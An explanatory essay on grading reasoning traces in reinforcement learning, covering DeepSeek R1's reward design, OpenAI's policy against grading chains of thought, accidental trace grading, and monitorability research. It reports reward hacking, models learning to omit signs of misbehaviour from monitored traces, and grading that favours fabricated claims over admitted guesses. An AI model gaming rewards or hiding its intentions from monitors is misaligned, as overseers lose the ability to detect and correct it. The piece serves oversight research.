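DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in R1's development and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and using a model trained to judge them encourages reward hacking and then requires retraining that model.

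For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* also rules out learned outcome graders, again citing reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. The objection about hacking therefore applies to any learned grader, whether it grades steps or answers. A program that compares answers or runs test cases is much harder to exploit.

Long traces make the judging problem worse. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768 tokens per rollout, and later 65,536. If a step averages 50 tokens, a 32,768-token trace has about 655 steps. A verifier that passes 99% of true steps, with independent errors, would wrongly flag at least one step in more than 99% of traces that long, even if every step were true. A reward based on the lowest step score would then carry very little information about the trace.

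DeepSeek did, however, grade one aspect of R1's traces. It added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This reward did not check accuracy, so an invented sentence in the target language would get full credit. The reward slightly lowered performance but made the traces easier to read.

A learned safety model also graded the whole response, including the trace, for harmful content. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, partly to interfere less with the reasoning. It used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

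### What has changed since R1

Judging steps has become easier in mathematics, where general reasoning models can now find many errors without special training. DeepSeek itself later trained a model to grade whole proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. For factual questions, researchers mostly grade individual sentences or atomic facts. Neither unit works well for suppositions and corrections, so defining a step in general reasoning remains a problem.

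Reward hacking also remains a problem, but DeepSeek's claim that it happens "inevitably", quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, now looks too strong. Gao and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues prevented most of the damage by limiting how much or how often step scores counted, though the improvement over outcome-only training was small.

The amount of computing needed depends on the kind of check. Nie and colleagues report that training Qwen3-1.7B took 29.28 GPU hours with FaithRL and 35.59 with ordinary GRPO. FaithRL took less time because the model wrote shorter traces, generating only about one-eighth as many tokens. Its GPU time per generated token was about 6.6 times as high, although some of that is overhead that doesn't depend on length. With traces of equal length, FaithRL would probably have taken more GPU time than GRPO.

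Sampling continuations takes far more compute than having a small verifier read each sentence once. R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per update. With ten graded steps in each rollout and eight continuations per step, every update would need 40,960 continuations. Checking claims against web searches, as in the long-form experiments, also requires extra hardware.

### The trace as evidence

OpenAI would object to grading the reasoning trace even if a perfect verifier were free, because its developers use automated monitors to check traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

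OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes the company's policy against directly grading traces while training reasoning models. The company bases this policy on earlier research, which found that rewarding a model when its trace looks well behaved can teach it to leave signs of misbehaviour out of the trace while continuing to misbehave.

A monitor and a grader can be the same language model reading the same text, but only the grader's verdict enters the reward and changes the probability of every token that led to it. A monitor's verdict might instead alert an engineer or pause a training run. The separation isn't perfect, because developers who keep adjusting the training until a monitor stops raising alerts are also selecting for traces that pass. But that selection comes from occasional human decisions, whereas a grader acts on every rollout.

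OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 recommending that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation. The guidelines also recommend live monitoring that can pause a run, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

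### When developers graded traces by accident

A developer may not always follow such a policy. OpenAI discovered that graders had scored traces in some of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

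A separate test gives some indirect support. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes more than 14,000 tasks that measure how well a model can alter its trace on request. In one, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time with traces of 10,000 characters, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is not on OpenAI's list of affected models, succeeded 0.2%. If accidental grading had taught GPT-5.4 Thinking general control over its traces, the difference would probably be larger. But a model could also learn to omit one kind of statement without getting better at following instructions about its trace.

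Redwood Research was more critical of Anthropic, arguing in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such incidents give a misleading picture of how well aligned current models are. Researchers might see a model behave badly and conclude that it made an honest mistake, when a misleading trace had hidden its intention. This is a critic's account of Anthropic's training, not a statement of the company's policy. Together with DeepSeek's use of a safety grader on R1's traces, it shows that leading developers do not all keep graders away from traces.

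### Does leaving a trace ungraded keep it informative?

Not grading the trace removes one threat to monitorability, but others remain. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a team at OpenAI that included Pachocki (2026) studied two indirect measures: how well models reason without writing a trace, and how well they control the trace when they write one. A model that can solve a task without a trace has less need to reveal its reasoning in one.

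Models reasoned better without a trace when they had certain changes in architecture and lower perplexity (better prediction of text). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their traces. Pachocki and colleagues call the measures of both abilities imperfect but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

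The earlier study, which The Decoder describes, found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The later study reports only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, so the results may reflect different models or training methods. Still, developers can't assume that training on answers alone will keep a trace hard to manipulate.

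Experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues raise a related doubt. When they trained a small model only on its answers, the trace often had almost no influence on those answers. Such an ungraded trace is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, and rewarding the trace's causal importance could make it better evidence. The experiments don't show whether this reward would preserve signs of misbehaviour in a much larger model.

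Concern about this grew when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He had also co-written a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored. Under the European Union's code of practice, that report goes to the EU's AI Office.

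By November 2026, OpenAI said it was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, and it had given outside assessors some access. Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* how Apollo Research plans to examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind this. Apollo plans to publish its findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details.

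OpenAI's leaders then proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), they want monitorability to be the main criterion for letting models pass the first limit. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, the measure that OpenAI's researchers had linked to better reasoning when a model produces no trace. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

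### Checking claims without spoiling the record

Developers can limit grading to the reasoning that the user will read. This approach was tested on MedAgent-R1, a medical agent, and a reward that included grades for the claims in its evidence summary greatly reduced fabrication. The model would lose no reward for writing "I'm guessing this date" in its ungraded reasoning, as long as the guess stayed out of the summary.

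GRPO still changes the trace when no grader scores it, because the trace's tokens share the rollout's advantage. But the pressure on the trace is less direct, because the model isn't rewarded for making the trace itself look good.

Another proposal is to grade factual claims against evidence and ignore what the trace reveals about the model's intentions. KnowRL, FSPO and FaithRL are close to this, since their verifiers check claims rather than intentions. But a factual grade can still discourage a model from admitting that it is guessing. Suppose a model doesn't know when Fleming received the Nobel Prize, but in two rollouts it correctly guesses 1945, the year given in the evidence. FSPO's verifier treats both sentences in the first trace as neutral.

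| Trace | Answer reward | Mean sentence score | FSPO total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't remember the year. I'll guess 1945." | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "Fleming received the prize in 1945." | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The model has no basis for the year in either rollout, so the second trace is fabricated. FSPO still makes that trace more likely and the admission less likely. With an outcome reward alone, both rollouts would earn the same reward, so neither would become more or less likely. FaithRL could penalise the admission more directly, because it has no neutral score and the supplied text doesn't support a sentence about the model's memory.

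A developer could exempt statements of uncertainty from grading, but if a neutral score would lower the trace's average, the verifier would have to leave those statements out of the calculation. The exemption would also give the model an incentive to phrase doubtful claims as guesses, which might be acceptable in a trace but less so in an answer.

Developers could also grade some traces and leave others ungraded for inspection, but the same parameters produce both. If grading teaches a model to stop mentioning its guesses on history questions, it may stop mentioning them on ungraded questions too. The closest thing to a test is OpenAI's accidental grading, which affected only some training runs and caused no clear loss of monitorability. But OpenAI didn't set out to compare graded and ungraded traces from the same model, so the incident doesn't establish how much grading is safe.

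Developers can avoid the problem by using the verifier only to choose among finished solutions, which leaves the model unchanged. This greatly reduced faulty steps in Uesato and colleagues' experiments on grade-school math. However, the system has to generate many solutions for every question, and inspectors need to see the rejected traces as well as the chosen one. If developers later train the model on the chosen solutions, it still learns to produce the kind of solution the verifier scores highly.

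The experiments with MedAgent-R1, KnowRL, FSPO and FaithRL measured errors, refusals or support from evidence, not whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour. They also used models with at most 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's concern is about much more capable models and a different kind of failure, so a lower fabrication rate in these experiments doesn't show that the concern is unfounded.
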